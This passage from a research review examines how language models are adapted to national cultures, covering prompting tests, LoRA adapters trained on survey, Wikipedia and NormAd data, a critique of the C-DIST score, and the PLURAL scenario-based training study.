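where d is a distance from 0 to 1. A positive score means that the prompt brought the model closer to the people surveyed.

| Model | Local language only | Adapting | Persona | Predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

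Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three ways of naming the country. Changing only the language barely helped, and it made three of the four models' answers slightly less similar to those of the people who speak it. GPT-5.4 evidently had information about Jordanians' values that it did not use when a user only said where they were from.

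That might be the right way to behave. A user from Jordan may not share the average Jordanian's views, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a model should move towards that average. The adapting prompt also only gave the user's country, with no instruction to tailor the answer. Every prompt, even the one for predictions, included an instruction to choose the option closest to "your view" if unsure. Clearer instructions might have produced larger differences.

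The improvements are modest even for prediction. GPT-5.4's distance from the human answers fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because the model gave one answer and the population gave many. In the invented example from the section on surveys, the best single answer would be 0.07 from the people of country A, who mostly agree, but 0.33 from the people of country B, who are divided. The score doesn't measure whether a model understands that a country is divided.

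The models did best where national differences are well known. Questions about religion produced the largest gains. For three of the four models, prediction helped most in Jordan. It helped much less for Britain, Canada and the United States, where it made Qwen's answers worse. GPT-5.4 overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and did not predict the very high trust that Chinese respondents reported, though some of those respondents may not have felt free to say otherwise.

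A model that predicts from reputation may also repeat what people wrongly believe about one another. The study can't show whether this happened, because its human data are people's own answers, not their guesses about their neighbours.

Adilazuarda and colleagues tested models without further training, using a prompt that combined two of these framings. The prompt assigned the model a persona and then asked whether a message was offensive by a country's norms, which calls for a prediction.

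## The experiment that compared the three sources

Adilazuarda and colleagues mainly wanted to know what a model learns from further training on survey answers, Wikipedia or NormAd, and whether a mixture works better than any one of them. They used prompting only as a baseline. They published the results in November 2025 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology.

### Cultures, models and adapters

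Adilazuarda and colleagues built on CultureLLM, keeping its nine cultures and adding Greek culture. Bangladesh represents Bengali culture, Brazil represents Portuguese, and the United States represents English.

Adilazuarda and colleagues adapted three models from 2024: Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. These have 8, 9 and 7 billion weights respectively, small enough that a single graphics processor can train an adapter for each. All three are far weaker than current models. Their developers had already tuned them to follow instructions, but the team also ran some tests on the *base* version of Llama, which hasn't had that tuning.

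They trained the adapters with a common method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model stores its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α / r) × BA

The width of the thin matrices is r, and α scales their product. Adilazuarda and colleagues set r to 64 and α to 16, and adapted two matrices in each layer of the model. This adds about 27 million weights to Llama, roughly a third of one per cent of the total.

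The researchers compared six sets of training data: the World Values Survey (WVS), Wikipedia and NormAd each alone, the WVS paired with each of the other two, and all three together. They trained one adapter for each combination of data set, culture and model, which made 180 adapters across ten cultures and three models. They repeated every run three times with different random seeds, which change details such as an adapter's starting weights.

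### What the adapters learned from

Each source had its own template, which labelled the parts of every training example. The table shows the parts in order, with an example for Arabic culture.

| Source | Parts of each example | Arabic example |
|---|---|---|
| WVS | Task, question, answer | Whether men make better political leaders than women; "strongly agree" |
| Wikipedia | Task, culture, description | Text from the article on Arab culture |
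| NormAd | Task, culture, country, background, rule of thumb, story, explanation | Notes on Egyptian etiquette, a rule based on them, a story and an explanation |

Only the survey template ends with a question and a short answer, as the tests do. NormAd comes fairly close, because its stories end with a question about whether the character's behaviour was socially acceptable, while the Wikipedia template contains no question.

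Adilazuarda and colleagues prepared the survey data using CultureLLM's method of paraphrasing 50 questions. For Wikipedia, they used one English article per culture, such as "Culture of Korea". The next table gives the amount of text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Culture | Wikipedia sentences | Wikipedia tokens | NormAd samples | NormAd tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 257 | 8,990 | 239 | 102,705 |
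| Bengali | 127 | 4,282 | 33 | 7,659 |
| Chinese | 388 | 13,929 | 134 | 35,988 |
| English | 434 | 15,632 | 209 | 82,144 |
| German | 171 | 6,322 | 76 | 21,209 |
| Greek | 250 | 11,806 | 69 | 23,961 |
| Korean | 150 | 5,678 | 27 | 6,784 |
| Portuguese | 186 | 10,286 | 77 | 19,022 |
| Spanish | 76 | 3,662 | 234 | 74,674 |
| Turkish | 143 | 6,573 | 35 | 15,391 |

Wikipedia and NormAd supplied very little text. The Spanish adapter had only 76 Wikipedia sentences to train on, and the Korean adapter had only 27 NormAd samples. Overall, NormAd supplied about four and a half times as much text as Wikipedia, but the ratio ranged from almost equal for Korean to 20 to 1 for Spanish.

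The NormAd samples evidently came from more countries than the study used to define its cultures. NormAd averages about 35 stories per country, so Iraq and Jordan alone could hardly supply 239. The study uses the United States to represent English culture, but its 209 English samples match the number of NormAd stories for all English-speaking countries.

### The tests

The main test reused CultureLLM's 59 datasets, which contain 68,607 texts. The mix of tasks differs by culture. The Chinese tests, for example, cover spam, bias and stance but include no dataset specifically for offensive language. The Chinese group is also the smallest, with 3,712 texts, compared with 14,973 for Arabic. The paper reports scores for Greek but lists no Greek test data.

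In a typical prompt, the model gets a message and must label it "Offensive" or "Not offensive" without explaining. Some responses contained no usable answer; in one, the model repeated a tweet and added a few words. Adilazuarda and colleagues recorded how often this happened, because a model that gives no usable answer can fail the test without misjudging any message.

They also ran MMLU to check for damage to the models' general knowledge.

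### How C-DIST works

If training really teaches a model about particular cultures, the Korean adapter should do better than the others on Korean messages, the Turkish adapter on Turkish messages, and so on. Adilazuarda and colleagues therefore tested every adapter on every culture's data and introduced a score called *C-DIST*, for cultural distinctiveness. Let Mᵢⱼ be the F1 of the adapter for culture i on the tests for culture j. For n cultures,

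C-DIST = (1/n) × Σᵢ (Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ).

Each term divides the F1 of a culture's own adapter by the best F1 that any adapter achieved on the same tests. This adjusts for some cultures' tests being harder than others. The score is 1 if every adapter is the best on its own culture's tests, and lower otherwise.

The following example uses real F1 scores for three of the ten cultures, from the base version of Llama after training on the WVS.

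| Adapter | Arabic tests | German tests | Korean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 11.0 | 24.8 | 26.5 |
| German | 18.8 | 34.4 | 31.5 |
| Korean | 26.8 | 38.1 | 40.1 |
| Own adapter ÷ best adapter | 0.41 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The average of the bottom row is 0.77. The Korean adapter was the best on all three cultures' tests, and on the Arabic tests it scored more than twice as high as the Arabic adapter. With all ten cultures included, C-DIST for this model was 0.78 and the Korean adapter was the best on seven of them, so C-DIST can be near 0.8 even when there is very little specialisation.

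### Training on survey answers alone

The instruction-tuned Llama had a similar C-DIST of 0.76 after training on the WVS, but this time the Spanish adapter did best on the tests for eight of the ten cultures. Adilazuarda and colleagues call this *cultural interference* and conclude that survey training makes the adapters too alike.

Survey training didn't reliably improve F1 either. F1 for the base version of Llama rose from 23.8 without training to 27.2, but for the instruction-tuned version it fell from 30.0 to 28.0 in the run reported in detail, and averaged 29.6 over the three runs. The instruction-tuned version's share of invalid responses, however, fell from 21 to 11 per cent. Adilazuarda and colleagues infer that the survey examples taught the models to answer in the required form, but not necessarily to understand cultural values.

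They also trained a single adapter on the survey answers of all ten cultures. It raised the instruction-tuned Llama's average F1 to 34.6, compared with 28.0 for separate adapters. By contrast, CultureLLM had found that separate models did better than a combined one. If the separate adapters had learned something valuable about their own cultures, the combined adapter should have done worse than it did. But it was also trained on more examples, which may have helped.

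### Adding Wikipedia and NormAd

The table shows results averaged over three runs. "F1" here means the score on the 59 datasets, and the first row is for the models with only a prompt.

| Training data | C-DIST: Llama | C-DIST: Gemma | C-DIST: Qwen | F1: Llama | F1: Gemma | F1: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 30.0 | 40.4 | 49.1 |
| WVS | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 29.6 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
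| Wikipedia | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 35.4 | 36.7 | 44.2 |
| NormAd | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 38.4 | 37.1 | 48.3 |
| WVS + Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 31.2 | 37.3 | 46.0 |
| WVS + NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 40.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 38.2 | 37.9 | 44.1 |

Most of the improvements were in Llama's results. Adding NormAd to the WVS raised Llama's C-DIST from 0.76 to 0.89 and its F1 from 29.6 to 40.9. Standard deviations between runs were at most 2 F1 points for these two mixes, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Training on NormAd alone produced most of this improvement, so Llama gained little from also having the survey answers.

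Adding NormAd to the WVS barely changed the other two models. Gemma's C-DIST rose from 0.81 to 0.83 and Qwen's from 0.92 to 0.94, while their F1 scores changed by less than a point. With only three runs each, Gemma's rise in C-DIST could be chance, though Qwen's probably isn't. Neither model did better with any of the six kinds of training than with a prompt alone.

Wikipedia was less useful than NormAd. Adding Wikipedia to the survey answers raised Llama's C-DIST by 0.02 but lowered Gemma's by 0.01 and Qwen's by 0.02. Only the mix of WVS and NormAd made the adapters more distinct than survey data alone for all three models, although the abstract states that both Wikipedia and NormAd do so "consistently". Combining all three sources gave Gemma and Qwen their lowest C-DIST scores and returned Llama's to 0.76.

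Adapters trained on only one source give the most direct comparison between descriptive text and survey answers. For Llama, the NormAd adapter clearly beat the WVS adapter on both measures. For Gemma, it was slightly worse on both, and for Qwen the two were nearly equal.

In the detailed results, only Llama's Spanish adapter was the best on its own culture's tests after training on WVS and NormAd together, compared with two adapters after training on the WVS alone. Llama's average C-DIST still rose because the other adapters came closer to the best one, so the increase doesn't mean that the adapters had specialized by culture.

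### What happened to general knowledge

The largest changes in the whole experiment were on MMLU. Adilazuarda and colleagues scored this test with F1 as well.

| Training data | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| WVS | 42.8 | 45.3 | 68.3 |
| Wikipedia | 26.3 | 8.2 | 58.3 |
| NormAd | 19.6 | 8.1 | 65.6 |
| WVS + Wikipedia | 49.0 | 47.1 | 68.2 |
| WVS + NormAd | 50.4 | 55.2 | 67.5 |
| All three | 52.6 | 64.9 | 67.3 |

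Without training, Llama scored 45.4. The paper gives no such baseline for Gemma or Qwen.

Gemma scored 8.1 on MMLU after training only on a few dozen NormAd stories about etiquette. The score was this low mainly because Gemma usually failed to give a valid answer, not because it had forgotten nearly everything it knew. MMLU questions have four options, labelled A to D, and Gemma gave no valid letter 83 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Llama and 10 per cent for Qwen, whose score fell by only a few points. The marking program recorded "A" whenever it found no letter. If the four letters are equally common as right answers, a model that always answers "A" gets an F1 of 40 on questions where A is right and 0 on the others, for an average of 10, which is close to Gemma's score.

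The paper gives no rate of invalid answers for Wikipedia alone, but Gemma's almost identical score suggests the same problem. It also calls the NormAd rates "purposely inflated" without explaining why. In a preprint of the paper, Adilazuarda and colleagues suggested that the low scores were probably due to "reduced instruction-following ability".

Adding the WVS reduced invalid MMLU answers to zero in every mix, which explains why the scores recovered. It doesn't explain why Gemma scored 64.9 after training on all three sources but only 45.3 after training on the WVS alone, since it gave no invalid answers in either case. Articles about national cultures are unlikely to have taught Gemma the subjects MMLU tests, such as chemistry.

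Adilazuarda and colleagues also argue that survey training interferes with factual knowledge, citing MMLU scores that varied widely between adapters. The base version of Llama scored 35.1 without an adapter, 48.7 with the Bengali one and 19.7 with the Turkish one. They describe an improvement for the instruction-tuned version, but their figures show its average falling from 45.4 to 42.8.

Translating the survey data into each culture's language made little difference on average. The instruction-tuned model's English adapter scored 42.8 without translation and 49.2 with it, even though the English data needed no translation. Differences of about six points between single adapters may therefore be unrelated to the content of the training data.

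### How Adilazuarda and colleagues explain the results

Adilazuarda and colleagues first considered whether some sources describe cultures in more distinct terms. They used the program LaBSE to convert the training texts into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then plotted each list as a point. In the survey data, Arabic and Chinese formed separate clusters, but most other cultures overlapped. They initially took this as a sign that surveys make cultures hard to tell apart. However, the cultures also overlapped in the Wikipedia and NormAd data, so they concluded that differences in meaning were not the main cause. Overlap is expected in the survey data anyway, because every culture's examples contain the same questions and only the answers differ.

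The researchers' preferred explanation is that the sources complement one another. NormAd contains concrete rules and situations that can teach a model to apply norms when making decisions. Wikipedia supplies broad factual background that keeps the model's general knowledge stable, and the survey adds information about abstract values. The emphasis on situations fits the weak link that Yao and colleagues later found between questionnaire answers and specific judgements, though their evidence concerns people, not how models learn.

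The explanation fits Llama's results better than those of the other models. If concrete situations were what mattered, NormAd alone should also have beaten the WVS for Gemma, but it did not. Adilazuarda and colleagues also did not test the mechanism directly, which they could have done by giving a model NormAd's rules without the stories. Wikipedia's supposed stabilising effect appeared only when it was combined with survey data, since Wikipedia alone lowered Llama's MMLU score to 26.3.

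The researchers recommend the WVS with NormAd as a "strong default" for developers who want culturally distinct behaviour without losing factual knowledge, with Wikipedia as an optional addition. But adding Wikipedia to that mix lowered C-DIST by 0.08 to 0.13 in all three models, so developers who prioritise distinctiveness may do better without it.

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, did not repeat the experiment but cites its finding that survey training makes cultures more alike. The paper treats this finding as consistent with problems in how researchers compare models with survey respondents. In Libovický's tests, an older model called Mistral came about as close to Americans' average answers as people in other Western countries do. But the connections between its answers to different questions were much less similar to Americans' than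 those of any two national populations in the comparison were to each other.

### Limitations they acknowledge

Besides the biases of the three sources, Adilazuarda and colleagues acknowledge that both the training and the test data are unbalanced across cultures. They tried to limit the effect by giving each culture equal weight in the averages, comparing adapters only on the same culture's tests, and repeating the runs. They left the amounts of data unequal because developers face the same imbalances in practice, but they warn that the results may partly reflect how much data each culture had.

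The detailed results for Llama show no simple link between the number of NormAd samples for a culture and the effect of adding them. Arabic had the most samples, 239, and its adapter rose from 42 to 80 per cent of the best adapter's score on Arabic tests. But the Portuguese adapter rose from 64 to 99 per cent with 77 samples, and the Turkish adapter rose from 80 to 98 per cent with 35. The Chinese adapter fell from 100 to 75 per cent with 134 samples.

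They also acknowledge that their tests cover only a few culturally sensitive tasks and leave a wider study of behaviour to future work. They never asked a model for advice, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether an adapter trained on NormAd would give the woman in Amman a better answer than one trained on the survey.

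## What the scores in that experiment show

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that training on survey data makes cultures too alike and that descriptive text helps keep them distinct. Both conclusions rest mainly on C-DIST, which is a poor measure of distinctness. The paper's appendix contains the underlying scores for Llama, which allow a more direct test of the conclusions.

### A perfect score without any differences

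C-DIST is the average, across cultures, of the score of a culture's own adapter divided by the best score any adapter achieves for that culture. C-DIST would equal 1, which Adilazuarda and colleagues treat as the ideal score, even if all the adapters were identical, because each culture's own adapter would then tie for the best score.

The next table shows three invented sets of adapters. Each cell gives an adapter's F1 on the Arabic, German and Korean tests, in that order.

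| Adapter | Identical | Specialised | Specialised but uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 40, 50, 60 | 40, 25, 30 | 30, 25, 30 |
| German | 40, 50, 60 | 20, 50, 30 | 20, 40, 30 |
| Korean | 40, 50, 60 | 20, 25, 60 | 40, 50, 60 |
| C-DIST | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Average F1 on own culture's tests | 50.0 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| Average F1 on other cultures' tests | 50.0 | 25.0 | 32.5 |

C-DIST does not distinguish the first set from the second. It also ranks the third set below the first, even though the third set's adapters do better on their own cultures and the first set's adapters make no distinction between cultures. The Korean adapter in the third set is stronger than the other two, which is enough to lower the score.

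An untrained model, used for every culture with the same questions, would also score exactly 1, which is higher than the 0.94 scored by the best trained set of adapters in the experiment.

Random variation also lowers the score, because the formula compares one adapter with the highest-scoring of ten. If ten adapters all had a true F1 of 40, and their measured scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 4, the best would typically score about 46 and C-DIST would be around 0.87. Llama's best C-DIST, after training on the WVS and NormAd, was 0.89.

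The scores undermine the claim that survey training makes cultures alike. Llama's C-DIST after survey training was only 0.76, and it would have moved towards 1 if the adapters' scores had become more alike. The adapters differed a great deal, mostly in general quality. Averaged over all ten cultures' tests, the Spanish adapter reached 98 per cent of the best score and the Bengali adapter only 60 per cent.

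Qwen had the highest C-DIST after survey training, 0.92, and its F1 differed by only about a point from the untrained model's. One explanation is that the adapters hardly changed Qwen and so stayed similar to one another. The paper gives full numerical results only for Llama, so nobody can confirm this from the published figures.

### Own culture against other cultures

A more direct approach is to compare adapters' scores on their own culture's tests with their scores on other cultures' tests. Each adapter and each culture's tests count equally in both averages, so an unusually strong adapter or an easy set of tests can't create a difference.

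The next table does this for the instruction-tuned Llama. The averages for other cultures, the differences and the counts are new calculations from the matrices in the appendix, and Adilazuarda and colleagues do not report them. A score of 1 represents the best F1 any adapter achieved on that culture's tests.

| Training data | Own culture (C-DIST) | Other cultures | Difference | Own adapter was best |
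|---|---|---|---|---|
| WVS | 0.76 | 0.72 | +0.04 | 2 of 10 |
| WVS + Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.79 | −0.01 | 2 of 10 |
| WVS + NormAd | 0.89 | 0.81 | +0.08 | 1 of 10 |

In the matrix for WVS and NormAd, the Bengali and Korean columns contain no 1.00, although the best adapter on each culture's tests should score 1.00 by definition. Dividing each of the two columns by its highest entry corrects this and reproduces the published C-DIST of 0.89. The difference between adapters' scores on their own culture and on other cultures is 0.08 with or without the correction.

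With Wikipedia added to the survey data, an adapter trained for a culture did no better on that culture's tests than an adapter trained for a different one. Adding NormAd gave the matching adapter a modest advantage. C-DIST rose by 0.13, and the average on other cultures' tests rose by 0.09. So about two thirds of the apparent gain in distinctness also appeared when the adapter and the culture didn't match.

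To estimate whether the remaining advantage could be luck, one can pair adapters and tests at random, so that the Turkish adapter might count as the "right" one for Greek, and see how often an advantage of the same size appears. This would happen roughly one time in ten for the WVS alone and one time in 40 for the WVS and NormAd together. The latter result is decent evidence of some specialisation in this one matrix. It is weaker evidence that NormAd caused the specialisation, because the increase from 0.04 to 0.08 is well within the range of chance.

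The counts of winning adapters are even less encouraging. If culture made no difference, one adapter in ten should come first on its own culture's tests, and the actual count was close to that. Most of the wins are also weak evidence that culture mattered, since the Spanish adapter won almost everywhere after survey training, and the Korean adapter won in Korean, Arabic, Bengali, German and Turkish when Wikipedia was added. Only the Chinese adapter, after training on the survey alone, came first on its own tests and nowhere else.

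Results for the base version of Llama are similar, and for this model the appendix includes the original F1 scores. After survey training, adapters averaged 27.0 on their own cultures' tests and 27.2 on the others. But C-DIST was 0.78, slightly higher than for the instruction-tuned version, where adapters did have a small advantage on their own cultures' tests.

### The claim about Wikipedia

Adding Wikipedia lowered C-DIST for Gemma and Qwen, contrary to the abstract's claim that it "consistently" helps. Gemma's drop of 0.01 is no larger than the variation between runs. Qwen's drop of 0.02 is about three times that variation, so it is probably real, though tiny.

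The wording seems to be left over from an earlier draft. In the preprint, Adilazuarda and colleagues named both sources in the heading of the section on improved C-DIST and wrote that adding them "significantly enhances" distinctness. In the published version, they name only NormAd in that heading and say that adding it "often" helps. They also describe most of the improvements as statistically significant, but don't say which test they used. The abstract on the paper's conference page goes further and says that the approach improves classification, which was true of Llama but not of the other two models.

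It is also unclear how the repeated runs relate to the detailed tables. The published paper reports means and standard deviations over three random seeds, but the appendix lists only one seed. The preprint gives identical means without standard deviations, so those may already have been averages of three runs. Either way, each matrix in the appendix appears to be a single set of results, so the comparison above can't show how much the own-culture advantage would vary if the team retrained the adapters.

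### Untrained models as the baseline

With the right data, adapters outperformed the original Llama model, but in the published averages they never outperformed the original Gemma or Qwen. Llama's best F1 with an adapter was 40.9, about the same as Gemma's 40.4 and eight points below Qwen's 49.1, both without adapters. On these tests, the choice of model affected scores more than the choice of cultural data.

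The averages combine large gains and large losses. Survey training raised Gemma's score on the Spanish tests from 27.4 to 37.2 but cut its score on the English tests from 46.3 to 33.9. Gemma's scores rose for five of the ten cultures and fell for the other five, while Qwen's rose for four and fell for six. Llama's average on the Spanish tests fell from 39.1 to 25.9, although Adilazuarda and colleagues write that all of its adapters improved performance on them. They may have been thinking of the Spanish adapter, which did well on nearly every test.

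After survey training, Gemma and Qwen probably became worse at judging the messages they had been able to answer before. Without training, Gemma gave no usable answer to 12 or 13 per cent of the test messages, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses, and Qwen to between 7 and 9 per cent. After training, both models answered every message in the required form. That should have raised their scores, because an unusable answer can't be correct, but both scores fell by about a point.

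One important reservation favours the adapters. For the base version of Llama, the paper's F1 for each culture averages the scores of all ten adapters on that culture's tests, including the nine trained for other cultures. On the Arabic tests, for example, the reported 17.2 is the average of scores from 11.0 to 26.8, and the Arabic adapter had the lowest score. The researchers probably pooled the results of the instruction-tuned models too. Their count of invalid answers for the instruction-tuned Llama covers exactly 11 times as many responses as there were test messages, which would fit ten adapters plus the one trained on all cultures.

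In practice, a developer would switch on only the matching adapter. If Gemma's matching adapters had the same advantage as Llama's after training on WVS and NormAd, they would average about 43 rather than 40 and would beat the untrained model. For the base version of Llama, counting only the matching adapters slightly lowers the average. Since the paper doesn't give the matching scores for Gemma and Qwen, the safest reading is that nobody has shown the adapters to be better than the models they started from, though they may not have been worse.

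### What the tests measure

Li and colleagues chose these tests to capture cultural differences in what people find hateful or biased, but a test in Arabic also measures how well a model reads Arabic, recognises slang and follows the format. To isolate culture, researchers could have people from several cultures judge the same messages, then check whether each adapter's answers best match the judgments from its own culture.

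Some of the tests have little to do with culture. Three of the 59 are for spam detection. They contain only about 4 per cent of all the messages, but one of them supplies 1,000 of the 3,712 Chinese messages, and Chinese is the only culture whose adapter clearly stood out after survey training. Three of the six Korean datasets contain English posts from Twitter and Reddit. Six of the 11 Spanish tests use the same collection of comments on immigration news, with different questions, so any quirk of that collection affects six results.

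The wording of the prompts is another problem. The persona prompt in the main text names a country, but the prompts listed in the appendix don't, and only ask whether the sentence is offensive. At least some tests must have used the shorter wording, because the paper prints failed answers in which the model repeats it. The untrained models may therefore not have been told to consider a culture, which would make them easier to improve on than the same models given a good prompt.

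A model's F1 can also change because it labels messages offensive more or less readily. If 30 per cent of the messages in a test were offensive, a model that flagged every message would have a precision of 30 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 of 46, which is higher than Llama's average after any kind of training. If the researchers averaged this with the F1 for harmless messages, as is common, the result would be only 23, but it would still depend on how readily the model flags messages. The paper doesn't report precision, recall or the share of messages each adapter flagged. Part of Llama's gain from NormAd could therefore reflect a change in how readily it flags messages rather than a better grasp of what Arabic speakers or Koreans find insulting.

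### Mismatched countries and unequal amounts of data

The sources also disagree about which people each culture refers to:

| Culture | Survey answers | Wikipedia article |
|---|---|---|
| English | United States | Culture of England |
| Portuguese | Brazil | Culture of Portugal |
| Spanish | Argentina and Mexico | Culture of Spain |
| Bengali | Bangladesh | Culture of Bengal, which also covers parts of India |

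For English, Portuguese and Spanish, training on the WVS and Wikipedia together combined one country's values with another country's customs. The study lists the Spanish tests as coming from Argentina, Mexico and other parts of Latin America, but one message it quotes is a joke about giving a YouTuber a Goya, Spain's national film award. The Spanish adapter's Wikipedia text may therefore suit some of its tests better than its survey answers do, and nobody could tell this from the overall score.

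These mismatches make the comparison unfair to Wikipedia in particular. If an article about Portugal doesn't help a model classify Brazilian comments, that doesn't show encyclopedia text is a poor source, because an article about Brazil might have worked. But the mismatches can't fully explain the results. The Arabic, Chinese, German, Greek, Korean and Turkish articles at least roughly fit the cultures they stood for, and only the Chinese and Korean adapters came first on their own tests.

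The amount of training also varied. The researchers trained in batches of 32 examples for six passes through the data. Assuming one adjustment of the weights per batch, the Korean adapter trained on NormAd alone received six adjustments, because its 27 samples fitted into a single batch. The Arabic adapter received 48, and an adapter trained on some 500 survey examples received about 96. The NormAd and WVS adapters therefore differ in how much training they received as well as in content, and the mixtures add more training along with different content.

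The quantity of Wikipedia text may have affected the scores. The Spanish and Bengali adapters had the least of it, and after training on the WVS and Wikipedia they had the two lowest averages across all tests. The Spanish average fell from 98 per cent of the best score to 64 per cent. Bengali, however, had also come last after training on the survey alone, when every culture had about the same amount of data. Ten adapters are too few to separate the effects of quantity, content and chance.

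Adilazuarda and colleagues explain the results by the kind of text, but they didn't vary the kind of text while keeping the amount and the countries the same. The unequal amounts are a problem for that explanation, but not for a developer who wants to know what the available data can do.

### What survives, and what would settle it

The clearest finding is that training on 50 paraphrased survey questions per culture gave Llama's adapters little or no advantage on their own cultures' tests. This doesn't show that the survey made the cultures alike, or that better use of the survey would also fail.

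Llama's F1 was about nine points higher after training on NormAd alone than after training on the WVS alone. This difference is much larger than the variation between runs. Fewer invalid answers can't explain it, since Llama gave slightly more of them after NormAd (11.7 per cent) than after the WVS (10.8 per cent). Something in the NormAd data helped this model with these tests, but we don't know whether it was the cultural content, because the study had no comparison with text that isn't about culture.

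The most useful addition would be a comparison with training on non-cultural stories. A team could train on the same number of stories in NormAd's template, ending in the same kind of question, but about, say, the rules of board games. If Llama's F1 rose by nine points again, the improvement would have nothing to do with culture. Another version would keep NormAd's stories but shuffle the cultures, so that the adapter for Korean learned Turkish etiquette under a Korean label. Any gain from cultural learning should then disappear from the Korean tests, while general benefits of the training would remain.

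To compare the sources fairly, the team would also need equal amounts of articles, survey answers and norms from the same countries. For Portuguese, that could mean using Brazil for all three and cutting each source to the length of the shortest. For Gemma and Qwen, the easiest step, which needs no new training, would be to publish every adapter's F1 on every culture's tests for each run, along with the original model's scores. Readers could then check whether the matching adapters beat both the other adapters and the original model.

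## Whether the source or the format of the data matters

Training on NormAd helped Llama much more than training on the World Values Survey (WVS) did. But NormAd's stories differ from survey questions in format as well as source, and either difference could explain the larger improvement.

A developer can change the format without changing the source. A Jordanian's survey answer about making her parents proud could become a story in which a daughter chooses a career, and the note about younger Egyptians deferring to older ones could become a question with four options. Developers need different material if the source matters, but if the format matters, they can keep the surveys, whose samples are known, and rewrite the answers as situations.

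### Turning survey records into scenarios

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, rewrote survey answers from the joint data of the WVS and the European Values Study into about 500,000 examples from 20 countries. They chose 100 respondents from each country to match the national mix of sex, age and education. They sorted the questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 about how people should behave or which goals are worth pursuing. This excluded questions about the state of the world, such as whether elections are fair, which CultureLLM had included.

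Language models then processed each respondent's answers in two stages. In the first, a model received the person's country, age, sex and education, along with one group of questions and the person's answers. It wrote five situations in which the person might ask an AI for advice, each with one short reply that fitted the answers and one that went against them. In the second stage, a model expanded both replies into full chatbot-style answers. Multiplying 2,000 respondents by 41 groups and five situations per group gives 410,000 examples, somewhat fewer than the stated total.

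One respondent is a Brazilian woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education. In one of her examples, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises the worker to stay out of it and report the danger through official channels, while the rejected reply encourages joining. The language model supplied the factory, the accidents and all the arguments, so the reasons in the preferred reply may not be the respondent's.

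To check how much information about countries remained after the rewriting, Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89.4 per cent of the time with the original answers and 78.0 per cent with the generated replies, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They converted the replies into lists of numbers and subtracted the rejected reply from the preferred one to remove details that both shared, such as place names.

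However, the language model had each respondent's country when it wrote the replies. Some of the 78 per cent could therefore reflect what it learned about Brazil or Japan in training. The researchers could measure this by giving Brazilian profiles the answers of Japanese respondents and running the classifier again. They checked 50 examples by hand and found 98 per cent faithful to the survey answers, although some had misplaced details, such as a cannabis shop in Japan.

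### Changing the source but not the format

Agarwal and colleagues used the examples to train separate adapters of Llama 3.1 for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They used *direct preference optimization*, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another. For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, the penalty is

−log σ(β × [log(q(y⁺) / q₀(y⁺)) − log(q(y⁻) / q₀(y⁻))]),

where q is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, q₀ is the probability from the original model, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The penalty falls as the model comes to favour the preferred reply more strongly than the original model did.

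The test used a separate framework called GLOBE, which draws on answers from more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. It scores each society on nine dimensions, such as how far people accept unequal power. The models responded to 900 dilemmas, and another language model scored the responses on the same dimensions. Training cut the average error by between 15.7 per cent (Japan) and 27.7 per cent (India). Telling the untrained model where the user came from cut it by only 1.4 to 6.3 per cent. Training for Brazil did not lower Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which was 63.2 per cent before training and 63.7 per cent after.

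To test whether the survey answers themselves mattered, Agarwal and colleagues made a second Indian dataset from PersonaHub, a collection of invented character sketches. They put about 1,300 sketches that mentioned India through the same two stages with the same language models. With about 5,000 examples from each source, the PersonaHub data cut the error by 7.0 per cent and the survey data cut it by 18.1 per cent. The format and amount of data were the same, so this is good evidence that real answers help. But the comparison covers only India, and it tests survey answers against invented opinions, not against Wikipedia or written norms.

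Much of the improvement probably depended little on which country a model was trained for. Agarwal and colleagues found that the five trained models differed from one another by only 0.089 points on average, about 18 per cent of the 0.494-point difference between the real country profiles. For India, training reduced the error from 1.304 to 0.943. If the Indian model differs from the others by about the average amount, a model trained for another country would have an error of at most about 1.03 on India's profile, and so achieve about three quarters of the same improvement.

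Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies kept more of the variation, 23 per cent after one pass through the data and 30 per cent after two. Realistic scenarios therefore don't guarantee that models for different cultures stay distinct, and the training method also matters.

Agarwal and colleagues also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare pairs of replies and choose the one more typical of their country's values. The estimated chance that they would choose the PLURAL model's reply over the untrained model's was 72 per cent in India, 71 per cent in Japan and 58 per cent in Brazil, where the result could be luck. Some evaluators instead compared the PLURAL model with one trained on Community Alignment, a dataset of real people's preferences among chatbot replies. Their estimated chance of choosing the PLURAL model's reply was 62 per cent in India and 52 per cent in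 Brazil. The researchers used the 36 dilemmas on which the models' scores differed most, so people would probably notice less difference in everyday use.

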